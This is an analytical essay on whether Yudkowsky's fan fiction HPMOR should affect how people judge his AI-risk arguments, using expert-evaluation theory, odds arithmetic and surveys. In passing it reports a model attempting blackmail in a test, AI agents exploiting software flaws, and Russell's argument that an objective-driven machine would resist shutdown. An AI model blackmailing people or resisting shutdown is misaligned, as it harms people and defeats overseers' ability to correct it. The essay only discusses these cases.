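The crude version of the argument assumes that people who write fan fiction are wrong about AI, which hardly anyone would defend if it were stated outright. If Yudkowsky had spent those five years writing about tax law instead, his arguments about AI would be as good or bad as they are now. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule while daydreaming about a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves,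 and the daydream isn't evidence for or against it.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He posted the first chapter of HPMOR two years later, so the claim did not come from the fan fiction.

Many people who bring up the fan fiction are making an appeal to ridicule, which presents a claim as laughable instead of giving a reason against it. This can work on listeners who would be embarrassed to take the claim seriously, whatever the evidence. Critics can reject Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, without ridiculing it. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, concluded in a June post that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The same post described the risks of AI as enormous and called it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion".

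### Where a novel fits among a novice's evidence

The careful version of the argument is not a fallacy, because people have to judge speakers all the time. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He agreed that facts about a speaker can matter a great deal. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes while someone describes the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, even without checking the traffic.

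Writing a novel doesn't stop a person from understanding computers, so the novel can at most be a hint that its author is an amateur.

Goldman listed five places where a novice might look for better evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
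- their track records.

Neither a hobby nor the mere fact of having written a novel fits under any of these headings, though the novel's contents might. HPMOR promoted the author's employer, which bears on his interests. It also got some physics wrong after promising readers real science, and a layperson can learn this from a physicist. Those errors are a small, unflattering track record, though they concern conservation of energy rather than AI. A critic could properly argue from them, but arguing from the genre means adding a sixth kind of evidence to Goldman's list. Goldman did not claim that the list was complete, but the critic would still have to show that writing fan fiction is a sign of an unserious thinker.

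Yudkowsky's "best-known work" is also a poor guide to how he has spent his time. Most people know him for HPMOR, but a free story about Harry Potter will find more readers than a paper on decision theory, whoever writes them.

Some philosophers doubt that novices can judge experts well, even with good evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that a novice has little hope of settling a technical dispute directly, since experts' training gives them a large advantage, but it challenges the alternative of assessing the experts' reliability. If that challenge succeeds, it damages the careful version of the argument more than Goldman's approach, because the careful version relies on a much weaker clue.

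### How Yudkowsky does on Goldman's list

The clearest evidence that Yudkowsky is an amateur is his lack of credentials, which has nothing to do with Harry Potter. He skipped high school and never went to college. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing, but also called him stubbornly original. Goldman treated a degree as a kind of agreement among experts, because the people who award it vouch that the student has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Nobody has vouched for Yudkowsky this way. No university offered a degree in controlling superhuman machines when he started, but a degree in computer science or mathematics would have given novices some evidence of his expertise.

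His publications are weak evidence that he is not an amateur. Besides the 2008 book chapter, he has co-written papers on decision theory and on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that lets people correct it. But much of his technical writing appeared on LessWrong or through his own institute, where he did not need to satisfy an independent reviewer.

Endorsements of Yudkowsky are harder to interpret. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), his supporter Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks worked in the field and was endorsing Yudkowsky's ideas, though the quote comes through an ally. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, first took superintelligence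 seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, according to Konstantinou. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Altman was acknowledging Yudkowsky's influence, which does not mean he thinks Yudkowsky is right, and he was perhaps teasing him, since Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone.

Goldman also explained why a long list of people who agree may be worth little as evidence. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. A guru's devoted follower would agree either way, so a novice who has already counted the guru's opinion should not change their mind on hearing from the follower. By this test, readers who adopted Yudkowsky's views wholesale add no evidence, but a scientist who listened to him, looked for flaws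 and still agreed adds some. Several scientists with strong credentials share his concern.

Financial interests can influence what researchers conclude. Goldman cited research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Yudkowsky has worked for an institute that depends on donors who fear AI, and he has a book to sell on the subject. His opponents often work for companies that make AI. Because both sides have something to gain, a novice cannot use these interests to choose between them.

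Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example was an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people could not say in advance whether it will happen, but anyone in the city that day can look up and see. Yudkowsky's main prediction is unusually hard to check this way. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to confirm that he was right, and as long as people are alive, he can say that the dangerous machine has not arrived yet. A novice therefore has to judge him by his smaller forecasts.

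Several of those were wrong. As a teenager he looked forward to superintelligence and did not worry about what it might do to people. "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them," he wrote in 1998, in a passage that Konstantinou quotes. He has since reversed his position on the most important question in his field. It is to his credit that he can change his mind, but the reversal does not help his record as a forecaster. In the early 2000s his institute expected to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010, and it never did. He also failed to foresee that the leading systems would be language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

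Yudkowsky has also been right. He insisted that machines with general abilities could arrive within the lifetimes of people then living, when many found the idea funny. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano publicly exchanged forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. By the odds arithmetic that Yudkowsky teaches, the result favours him over Christiano by a factor of about two, though both had thought it unlikely.

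Yudkowsky's record is mixed, so a novice could reasonably rank him below a prominent AI scientist and above the average person with strong opinions about AI. His fan fiction doesn't affect that ranking.

### An invented example

A critic could still reply that most laypeople will never look up any of this. They know only that the man wrote fan fiction, and they want to know what to conclude from it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence could be.

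Imagine 1,000 people who write about AI. Half of them are serious, meaning that their technical arguments would stand up to expert scrutiny, and half are not. Suppose that 20 of the 500 serious writers also write fan fiction (4 per cent), and so do 60 of the 500 unserious ones (12 per cent). Fan fiction is then three times as common among the unserious. A reader who knows nothing about a particular writer should put the odds that the writer is serious at 1:1. On learning about the fan fiction, the reader multiplies those odds by 4/12, or one third:

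1:1 × 1/3 = 1:3

In this example, 20 of the 80 fan fiction writers are serious, so learning that a writer has written fan fiction lowers the chance that they are serious from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. If the real figures were similar, the careful version of the argument would have some merit. But nobody seems to have measured them, and the drop would be smaller if fan fiction were only slightly more common among unserious writers.

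Suppose that a competent expert reads the writer's technical work and reports on it. The fan fiction mattered only as a hint about the quality of that work, so it adds no information once the reader has the report. Statisticians say that the report "screens off" the hint. Among writers whose work the expert has approved, those who write fan fiction are about as likely to be serious as those who do not, so the ratio for the fan fiction goes from one third back to about 1. If the report alone justifies odds of 9:1 in the writer's favour, the reader should keep those odds and not reduce them to 3:1 because of the fan fiction. Likewise, if the report is damning and justifies odds of 1:9, the reader should not lower them to 1:27.

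The better the expert's report, the less the fan fiction matters. If the expert could check only half of the argument, the other half might be careless, and the fan fiction would still be some evidence of that. This applies to Yudkowsky because a large part of his argument concerns machines that do not exist yet, and nobody can test those steps directly. So the ratio for HPMOR may never return to exactly 1, but it should be much closer to 1 for someone who has read a good assessment of his work. At least two such assessments are free online and mostly in plain English.

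### Karnofsky's assessment of the institute

The first is by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He had read most of the Sequences and talked at length with the institute's supporters. His criticism was harsher than most jokes about Harry Potter. He thought withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating.

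Part of Karnofsky's critique concerned the institute's plan to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would match what people want. He imagined that the institute had done so and that 100 of the people in the world with the most intelligence and relevant experience had checked the proof of safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

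Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and carry it out. Nearly all software was a tool, and he saw no good argument that very powerful AI would have to be different. He suspected that by the time such an AI arrived, technology would have changed so much that the institute's theory of Friendliness would be irrelevant. He compared some of its work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

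The rest of Karnofsky's critique questioned the institute's competence, and here he did charge it with amateurism. He said it had few impressive endorsements and published little. Its supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also complained that Yudkowsky seemed to be concentrating on books for a popular audience, which did little to advance the theory or reach the people most likely to build AI. This was the closest he came to citing fiction, and he was objecting to how Yudkowsky spent his time.

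A layperson could have checked most of this second list without knowing any computer science. The careful version assumes that someone who cannot follow the technical argument has only the speaker's reputation as a novelist to judge by, but Karnofsky's list shows that there was much other evidence.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this." One commenter raised a concern that should worry Yudkowsky's admirers more than the fan fiction does. If the institute had ignored the standard books on running a non-profit, perhaps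 it was also ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

Yudkowsky replied that a safe design is a rare and difficult piece of mathematics, and that calling the program a tool does not make the mathematics much easier. Other commenters pointed out that people might follow a tool's long and complicated plan without understanding it, or might tire of approving each step. A systems administrator said that at work he would write a program that answered a question, then let it act by itself once it had answered reliably for a while.

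Karnofsky's suspicion that the institute was preparing for the wrong kind of machine has held up better than his hope that tools would remain the default. AI companies now sell agents that carry out tasks for their users, but they shape these agents by training them on data rather than by writing in a mathematically proven set of goals.

Muehlhauser brought up HPMOR in the exchange while defending the institute. He listed the story among the institute's successes because it had caught the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky answered that he had enjoyed it but that it was not enough to show that the institute was exceptional. He treated it as an achievement of modest relevance, which seems about right.

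According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had. The site's readers were evidently willing to hear that Yudkowsky's institute was amateurish from someone who had read the material. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met argued that, given the stakes, even a tiny chance of success would justify the money. He had rejected that argument in 2012, and he noted then that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

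### The Mechanize essay

In the second assessment, an essay published in November 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged a book instead of an organisation. Their main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares offer stories where they should offer evidence. The chapter meant to show why AI would turn against people contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems.

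Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful may produce an AI that wants something else, just as natural selection favored people who had children yet produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution and AI training are too different for this comparison. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what the brain learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too.

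In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares present real cases as signs of alien motives in AI, including a chatbot that praised Hitler and a model that attempted blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues replied that bigotry and blackmail are familiar human behavior. They also disputed the claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe. They expected AI to spend a long time in the same position as Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. During that time, engineers would find and fix problems.

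Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge was that no test could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that any coworker who brings cookies to the office is a poisoner.

S.K.'s reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that makes his arguments look worse than they are. This partly concedes the criticism of the book's style but doesn't show where the evidence is. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues gave a better answer, arguing that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so demanding examples from weaker ones rules out the possibility in advance. The commenter added that a sound logical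 argument should count for something. Another commenter thought the dispute over alien motives was beside the point, because a human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the point about Hitler.

Defenders answered the argument about evolution by saying that engineers can have fine control over a network without knowing which of many possible goals training has produced, since several could fit the same data. They answered the argument about the single try by saying that practice with weak systems is useful, but that some system will eventually be able to do irreversible harm, and the methods will have to work on that one. They also denied that the theory is untestable. They said Yudkowsky's predictions could easily have failed against those of people who thought general AI was impossible, and are hard to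 test only against those of people like Barnett, who also expect very powerful AI but think it will turn out well.

The disagreement is still open. The essay's claim that people "rarely, if ever" catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone described the systems of late 2025, and later ones could prove it wrong. Its three writers also run a company that would suffer if the public came to agree with Yudkowsky. Even so, a layperson can learn more about his competence from their essay than from jokes about HPMOR. Barnett and colleagues end with a dig that his ideas might make "interesting speculative fiction" but a poor guide to policy. By then they have given their reasons, and the dig is aimed at his argument rather than his fan fiction. They also warn against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders, and the same warning would apply to calling them fan fiction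 writers.

### Scientists who wrote stories

Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that respected scientists have also written fiction. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, published the story collection *The Voice of the Dolphins* in 1961. In its title story, highly intelligent dolphins help bring about disarmament. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), published a novel called *The Tempter* in 1959. A year later he warned in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Yudkowsky has a similar worry, and Wiener's novel is no reason to discount his warning.

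These examples refute the claim that serious people do not write stories. They are weaker evidence against the more careful claim that serious people tend not to write them, and they are not direct evidence about fan fiction, since both men invented their own characters.

The comparison also fails because Szilard and Wiener were established scientists before they published fiction. Readers of Szilard's dolphin story in 1961 could already know that he had helped to start the atomic age, so they did not need to judge his abilities from the story. When Yudkowsky began HPMOR in 2010, he had a couple of book chapters, a great many blog posts and no degree, and many readers first heard of him through HPMOR.

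## Does a shared story make AI risk advocates a fandom?

When Bender compared the writing of AI risk advocates to fan fiction, she was also calling its readers a fandom. That word can describe how people behave around a story they love. It can also be an accusation that people believe in AI risk out of loyalty to an author and to one another, and that outsiders can therefore disregard how many of them agree.

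### The book's fandom

Scholars of fandom use the word fairly precisely. Cornel Sandvoss, in his 2005 book *Fans*, defined it as regular and emotionally involved consumption of a popular story or text. Henry Jenkins, whose *Textual Poachers* (1992) helped found the field, described fans as people who also argue over interpretations, make their own stories and art from the material, campaign on its behalf and treat one another as a community.

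HPMOR's readers did all of this. They shared one very long text and searched it for clues so closely that some of their discoveries shocked Yudkowsky. According to Fanlore, they had a keyword for the dating site OkCupid, presumably to find one another. They filled their own group on the art site DeviantArt, no doubt encouraged by his offer of cameos. They also wrote dozens of fan fiction stories set inside HPMOR. In 2015 Yudkowsky asked them to nominate the book for a Hugo Award. When the book ended that March, the coordinator of its wrap parties announced more than 20 of them on four continents, and hoped to "use the momentum that HPMOR has brought this community". The readers also admired Yudkowsky, who knew it and once offered a donor credit with "my thousands of fanatic readers".

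Some Harry Potter fans thought this was worse than a fandom. In 2011 one of them wrote that Yudkowsky wanted recruits for his "apocalyptic+messianic cult" and donations for his institute. LessWrong's members also worried that they looked like a cult, and a 2012 discussion of the problem drew 247 comments, according to Fanlore. One commenter, who supported the institute, listed features that looked bad, such as a house where core members lived together and a claim to be the group best placed to deal with an apocalypse. Another replied that LessWrong, unlike most cults, tells people to question everything, including LessWrong.

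The book has a fandom, but AI risk advocates are a different and larger group, and many of them have no visible connection with the book. They share something closer to what Bender described, a stock of scenarios and terms that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others worked out. Some of these have gone back into fan fiction. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), one of the stories that Fanlore groups with HPMOR, a games company builds an AI to run an online My Little Pony game and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The story is a joke about ponies, but it also illustrates a real argument, that a machine may do what its makers specified instead of what they wanted.

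Fan-like customs are weak evidence about whether a group's beliefs are true. Mathematicians tell affectionate stories about Paul Erdős and count how many co-authors separate them from him, but this doesn't make their theorems any less sound.

### Burton and the wish to become a god

In *Rational Magic*, a spring 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, the novelist and religion columnist Tara Isabella Burton called HPMOR "perhaps old-school rationalists' most effective recruiting text" and argued that its appeal lies partly in a promise of becoming more than human. She noted that Harry "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god", and that reason gives him godlike power to understand and shape his world. She also quoted a passage about a future in which humanity's descendants live among the stars and weep on learning that death ever existed.

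Burton's main subject was a group of former rationalists who had turned to tarot, meditation and religious ritual. She thought they still had the rationalists' ambition but pursued it by different methods. Both groups believed in what she called "human godliness", the idea that people create the world around them as well as receive it. Burton had already written about fandom and religion in her book *Strange Rites*. The Publishers Weekly review of that book lists Harry Potter fandom among the places where she saw people looking for belonging and meaning.

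She describes Harry's ambition accurately, but the book treats it more critically than her essay suggests. Harry ends the story bound by a magical vow never to risk destroying the world. Her reading also explains enthusiasm about AI better than fear of it, because somebody who mainly wanted to exceed human limits would want superintelligence soon, as Yudkowsky did in his teens. She calls the story his "primary medium for recruiting people to his cause" but overlooks the Sequences, most of which he wrote before posting the first chapter.

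The Ayn Rand comparison on Fanlore is about novels that lecture, but a comparison between the readers would be more serious. In the 1950s and 1960s, Rand's novels drew young admirers into a circle in New York that prized reason and expelled people who disagreed with her. Yudkowsky wrote about this history on his blog in 2007, as a warning that a group devoted to reason can end up with one person as its final authority. Rand's circle would hardly have voted its harshest critic to the top of the page, as LessWrong's users did with Karnofsky.

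### How much the readers' agreement proves

A careful critic can drop the talk of cults and ask what the readers' agreement is worth. Suppose 20 people read the same book, join the same website and then all conclude that AI could kill everyone. A listener has heard fewer than 20 separate opinions. Goldman's guru and devoted follower are the extreme case, in which the second opinion adds nothing. For the cases in between, statisticians have a formula:

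effective number of people = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent people whose average estimate would be as accurate as the group's, where n is the number of people in the group and r is the correlation between their judgements. r is 0 when one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 when everybody makes the same mistake. The average of many independent estimates is more accurate than a single estimate because errors in different directions cancel out, which doesn't happen with errors that everyone shares.

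| r | Calculation for 20 people | They count as about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 / 2.9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 / 10.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 / 20 | 1 |

These values of r are invented, and nobody has measured the real one for HPMOR's readers, but the arithmetic shows why the objection deserves an answer. The effective number of readers can never rise above 1/r, so adding more readers barely helps. If r is 0.5, a thousand readers count as about two people, and three people who reached the same view independently would outweigh them.

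If HPMOR readers' opinions about AI are correlated, their agreement can count for almost nothing as evidence that they are right, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. The novel also has less to do with the correlation than critics suppose. It contains no case for AI risk, so someone who read nothing further would have no opinion about AI to share with other readers. Any correlation comes mostly from readers later reading the same essays, becoming friends and, in some cases, working at the same organisations. It is lower among those who checked the arguments for themselves, since each of them had a chance to find a flaw. Agreement among people who think the danger is exaggerated should also be discounted, because many of them trained in the same field and work for the same few companies.

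### Scientists who came by other routes

The best answer to this objection is to point to people who became worried without the book or the community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the obvious candidates. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the danger. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In other interviews that spring, he said he had changed his mind while trying to design computers that learn on as little power as a brain uses. He had come to think that ordinary digital computers have a large advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one digital model can each learn something different and then share it by copying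 the changes to their connections, while people have to explain things to one another in words, which is slow. He was also struck that GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time, knew far more than any person although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Bengio has described a similar change of mind. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. Because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, he came to think it might take only years, and he did not think anyone knew how to control it. He has also written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. Neither man had an obvious reason to want this conclusion, since it reflected badly on his life's work.

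Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the first edition of the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig in 1995, when Yudkowsky was a teenager. Near the end, they asked, "What if we do succeed?" Russell set out his mature answer in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective, and if they get the objective slightly wrong, a more capable machine will do more damage. Such a machine also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them.

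### Were these routes really separate?

None of the three credits HPMOR in these accounts, and Russell's question predates the story by 15 years. They are less independent of Yudkowsky himself. Russell and Norvig referred students to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for more on designing a friendly AI in the third edition of their textbook, which came out shortly before HPMOR began. Russell also drew on Bostrom, who had exchanged ideas with Yudkowsky for years. Bengio praised Russell's *Human Compatible* on its jacket.

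Hinton had also heard the argument long before it alarmed him. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that he had told Bostrom, at a meeting in London, that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070. Bostrom did not persuade him in the next eight years or so. Hinton changed his mind because of how the machines performed, and he knew much more about them than either Bostrom or Yudkowsky did.

The case for AI risk can be divided into two questions, whether machines could soon outdo people and whether people could control such machines. Hinton and Bengio bring their own evidence on the first. They may owe more to Yudkowsky's circle on the second, but that worry predates him. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Russell cites both Turing and Wiener.

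So a fair value of r for the three scientists is probably above zero and below the value for HPMOR's readers. If r were 0.3, another invented figure, the three would count as 3 / 1.6, or about 1.9 people, the same as the 20 readers at 0.5. A listener should also count the experts who looked at the same machines and disagreed, including LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken.

### The statement of 2023 and the letter of 2026

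A fandom of one Harry Potter story is a poor description of the people who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Hinton and Bengio head the list, and Time noted that it included the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, economists, physicists, legal scholars and pandemic scientists.

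The center attracted this range of signatories by asking them to agree to very little. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* observed that each additional claim would have made it more likely that someone the center wanted would refuse to sign. According to the same discussion, the security expert Bruce Schneier later posted "something like a retraction". He explained that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction". A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is, or why. The center also had funding from the effective altruist movement, which placed it close to Yudkowsky's circle, although many of the signatories were not.

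*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) is a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. It warns of a "real risk" that AI which automates AI research will advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that work down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and it doesn't mention extinction. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers the day after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison's blog gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

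About three quarters of the first day's signers worked at two companies. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Some had come from Yudkowsky's circle, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who used to work at MIRI. By the formula, colleagues who talk every day and share an employer count for far fewer than their number. But they also see the newest systems up close. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, based her comment on her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

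The signers' comments vary too much to read like a creed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote about "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic hoped an American-backed effort would protect "the liberties of the free world". According to the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it is hard to predict exactly how much automated research will speed up AI progress, so people who disagree about the risks could still sign it.

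### Readers who disagree with the author

HPMOR's readers also disagree about AI. David Brin, who called the story "terrific" in 2011, argued in a 2023 essay for Wired that AIs should have separate identities and hold one another accountable. Yudkowsky, by contrast, demands that companies stop. Emmett Shear, who liked the book enough to reread it, said in 2023 that if AI was advancing at a speed of ten and a pause would be zero, the world should aim for one or two. Karnofsky enjoyed the book but advised donors not to support its author's institute.

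Less prominent readers also disagreed. In 2011, Yudkowsky tied the release of chapters to his institute's fundraising. One reader quoted on Fanlore was saddened by this, because people could benefit from the story's lessons on reasoning without believing the institute's claims or even knowing about them. Another thought most readers were probably indifferent to the cause.

These cases refute the idea that reading the book gives people a set of beliefs about AI, but they don't show how common dissent is. Some of the disagreement is also fairly narrow, since Shear accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument and differs mainly on the odds.

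People can be AI risk advocates without admiring Yudkowsky. In her October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, Holly Elmore accused Yudkowsky of having wanted to "usurp the entire world". She meant MIRI's old hope of building a superhuman AI itself and using it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She thought nobody had consented to this. Shapira, who hosts the programme and volunteers for Elmore's campaign, replied that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work progressed, and that his idea of coherent extrapolated volition already took account of what humanity wants. Elmore wasn't persuaded, and she has blocked Yudkowsky.

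## How many researchers did the fan fiction bring into the field?

Some AI safety researchers trace their careers to HPMOR, but it is hard to say how many. The most relevant surveys covered effective altruism or work on the far future, both of which include much besides AI safety. They also reached mainly people who had stayed involved, and relied on their memories of how they started.

### Who took part in the best survey

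Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, ran the most useful survey from September to November 2020. Eli Rose, who ran it with a colleague, Claire Zabel, wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to learn what had brought promising people into longtermist work so that it could make better grants. Longtermist work aims to improve the far future, chiefly by lowering the risk of human extinction, and AI is one of its main concerns.

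Participation was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, most of whom had come to notice since mid-2017. Its guidance was that advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep each person they recommended from being magically barred from the field. The foundation invited 242 people, offered each of them $200, and got answers from 217, or 90 per cent. Rose guessed that the questionnaire took most of them about three hours.

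So few people declined that non-response can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Advisers could recommend only people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. An adviser with friends in the rationalist community would probably know more readers of HPMOR than one who had spent a career in public health.

The 217 respondents were not all AI researchers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do, including technical AI research, AI policy, other kinds of policy, and building the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Many were young and undecided, and about 15 per cent had a clear interest or experience in two or more areas, so Rose often had to make a debatable choice. A respondent who came in through HPMOR might therefore have been training neural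 networks, organising a student society, or still choosing a degree.

### Where they first met the ideas

Open Philanthropy asked respondents to tell their "origin story" in a paragraph or two and say how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas. Those related ideas were most often rationality and Bostrom's arguments about extinction. Someone who read HPMOR at fifteen and heard of effective altruism at twenty could therefore count as having started with the book. Rose read every answer and tagged it with where the respondent first met these ideas. About 15 per cent of respondents got more than one tag, either because they could not say which source came first or because they had found several independently at about the same time.

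Rose compared the results with the 2020 EA Survey, which was open to the whole effective altruist movement and had about ten times as many respondents. A "somewhat larger percentage" of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come from LessWrong and from HPMOR. Rose's commentary gives no more detail on the book, but its other figures limit how large the share could be. The most common source was personal contact, meaning a friend, partner or relative who was central to the story. Another person had played at least some part in 36 per cent of first contacts, and Rose counted about ten percentage points fewer, or roughly 26 per cent, as personal contact. HPMOR ranked lower, so it must have introduced fewer than about 57 of the 217.

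The true number was probably much lower, because respondents also named LessWrong itself, local and university groups, the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, and the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Some had started with Wait But Why, a popular blog that had summarised Bostrom's case about superintelligence.

Shares this small are imprecise even in a random sample. For example, about 4 per cent of respondents had first met the ideas in a class at school or university. A commenter on the results calculated a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.1 to 7.7 per cent for that figure. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share in about 95 out of 100 random samples. If ten respondents had named HPMOR, an invented number, the book's share would be 4.6 per cent, with an interval of about 2.5 to 8.3 per cent. Even that interval would be too narrow, because Open Philanthropy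 did not choose its respondents at random.

Rose was surprised to find that classes had introduced more respondents to the subject than Bostrom's work had. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the standard academic statement of the case for AI risk and the obvious respectable alternative to a Harry Potter story. His work must have been the first contact for fewer than about 4 per cent of respondents, though many more will have read him later. One of Rose's examples of an account that needed two tags is that of someone who read *Superintelligence* and separately came across 80,000 Hours.

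### Whether the survey caught the book's readers

The typical respondent first encountered the ideas at age 20, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. The median year was 2015, when Yudkowsky finished HPMOR. People of these ages might have found the ideas through a novel about a clever schoolboy, but they might just as easily have found them through university societies.

Rose warned that the survey best captured influences from about 2015 to 2018. Advisers had tried to recommend people who had become prominent recently, which tended to exclude anyone already well established by 2017, and they knew few people who had only just arrived. Rose cautioned readers about books and organisations that had most of their effect outside that period. HPMOR is a good example because it had been running since 2010, and somebody who discovered it in its first year and quickly became a well-known researcher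 could easily have been left out.

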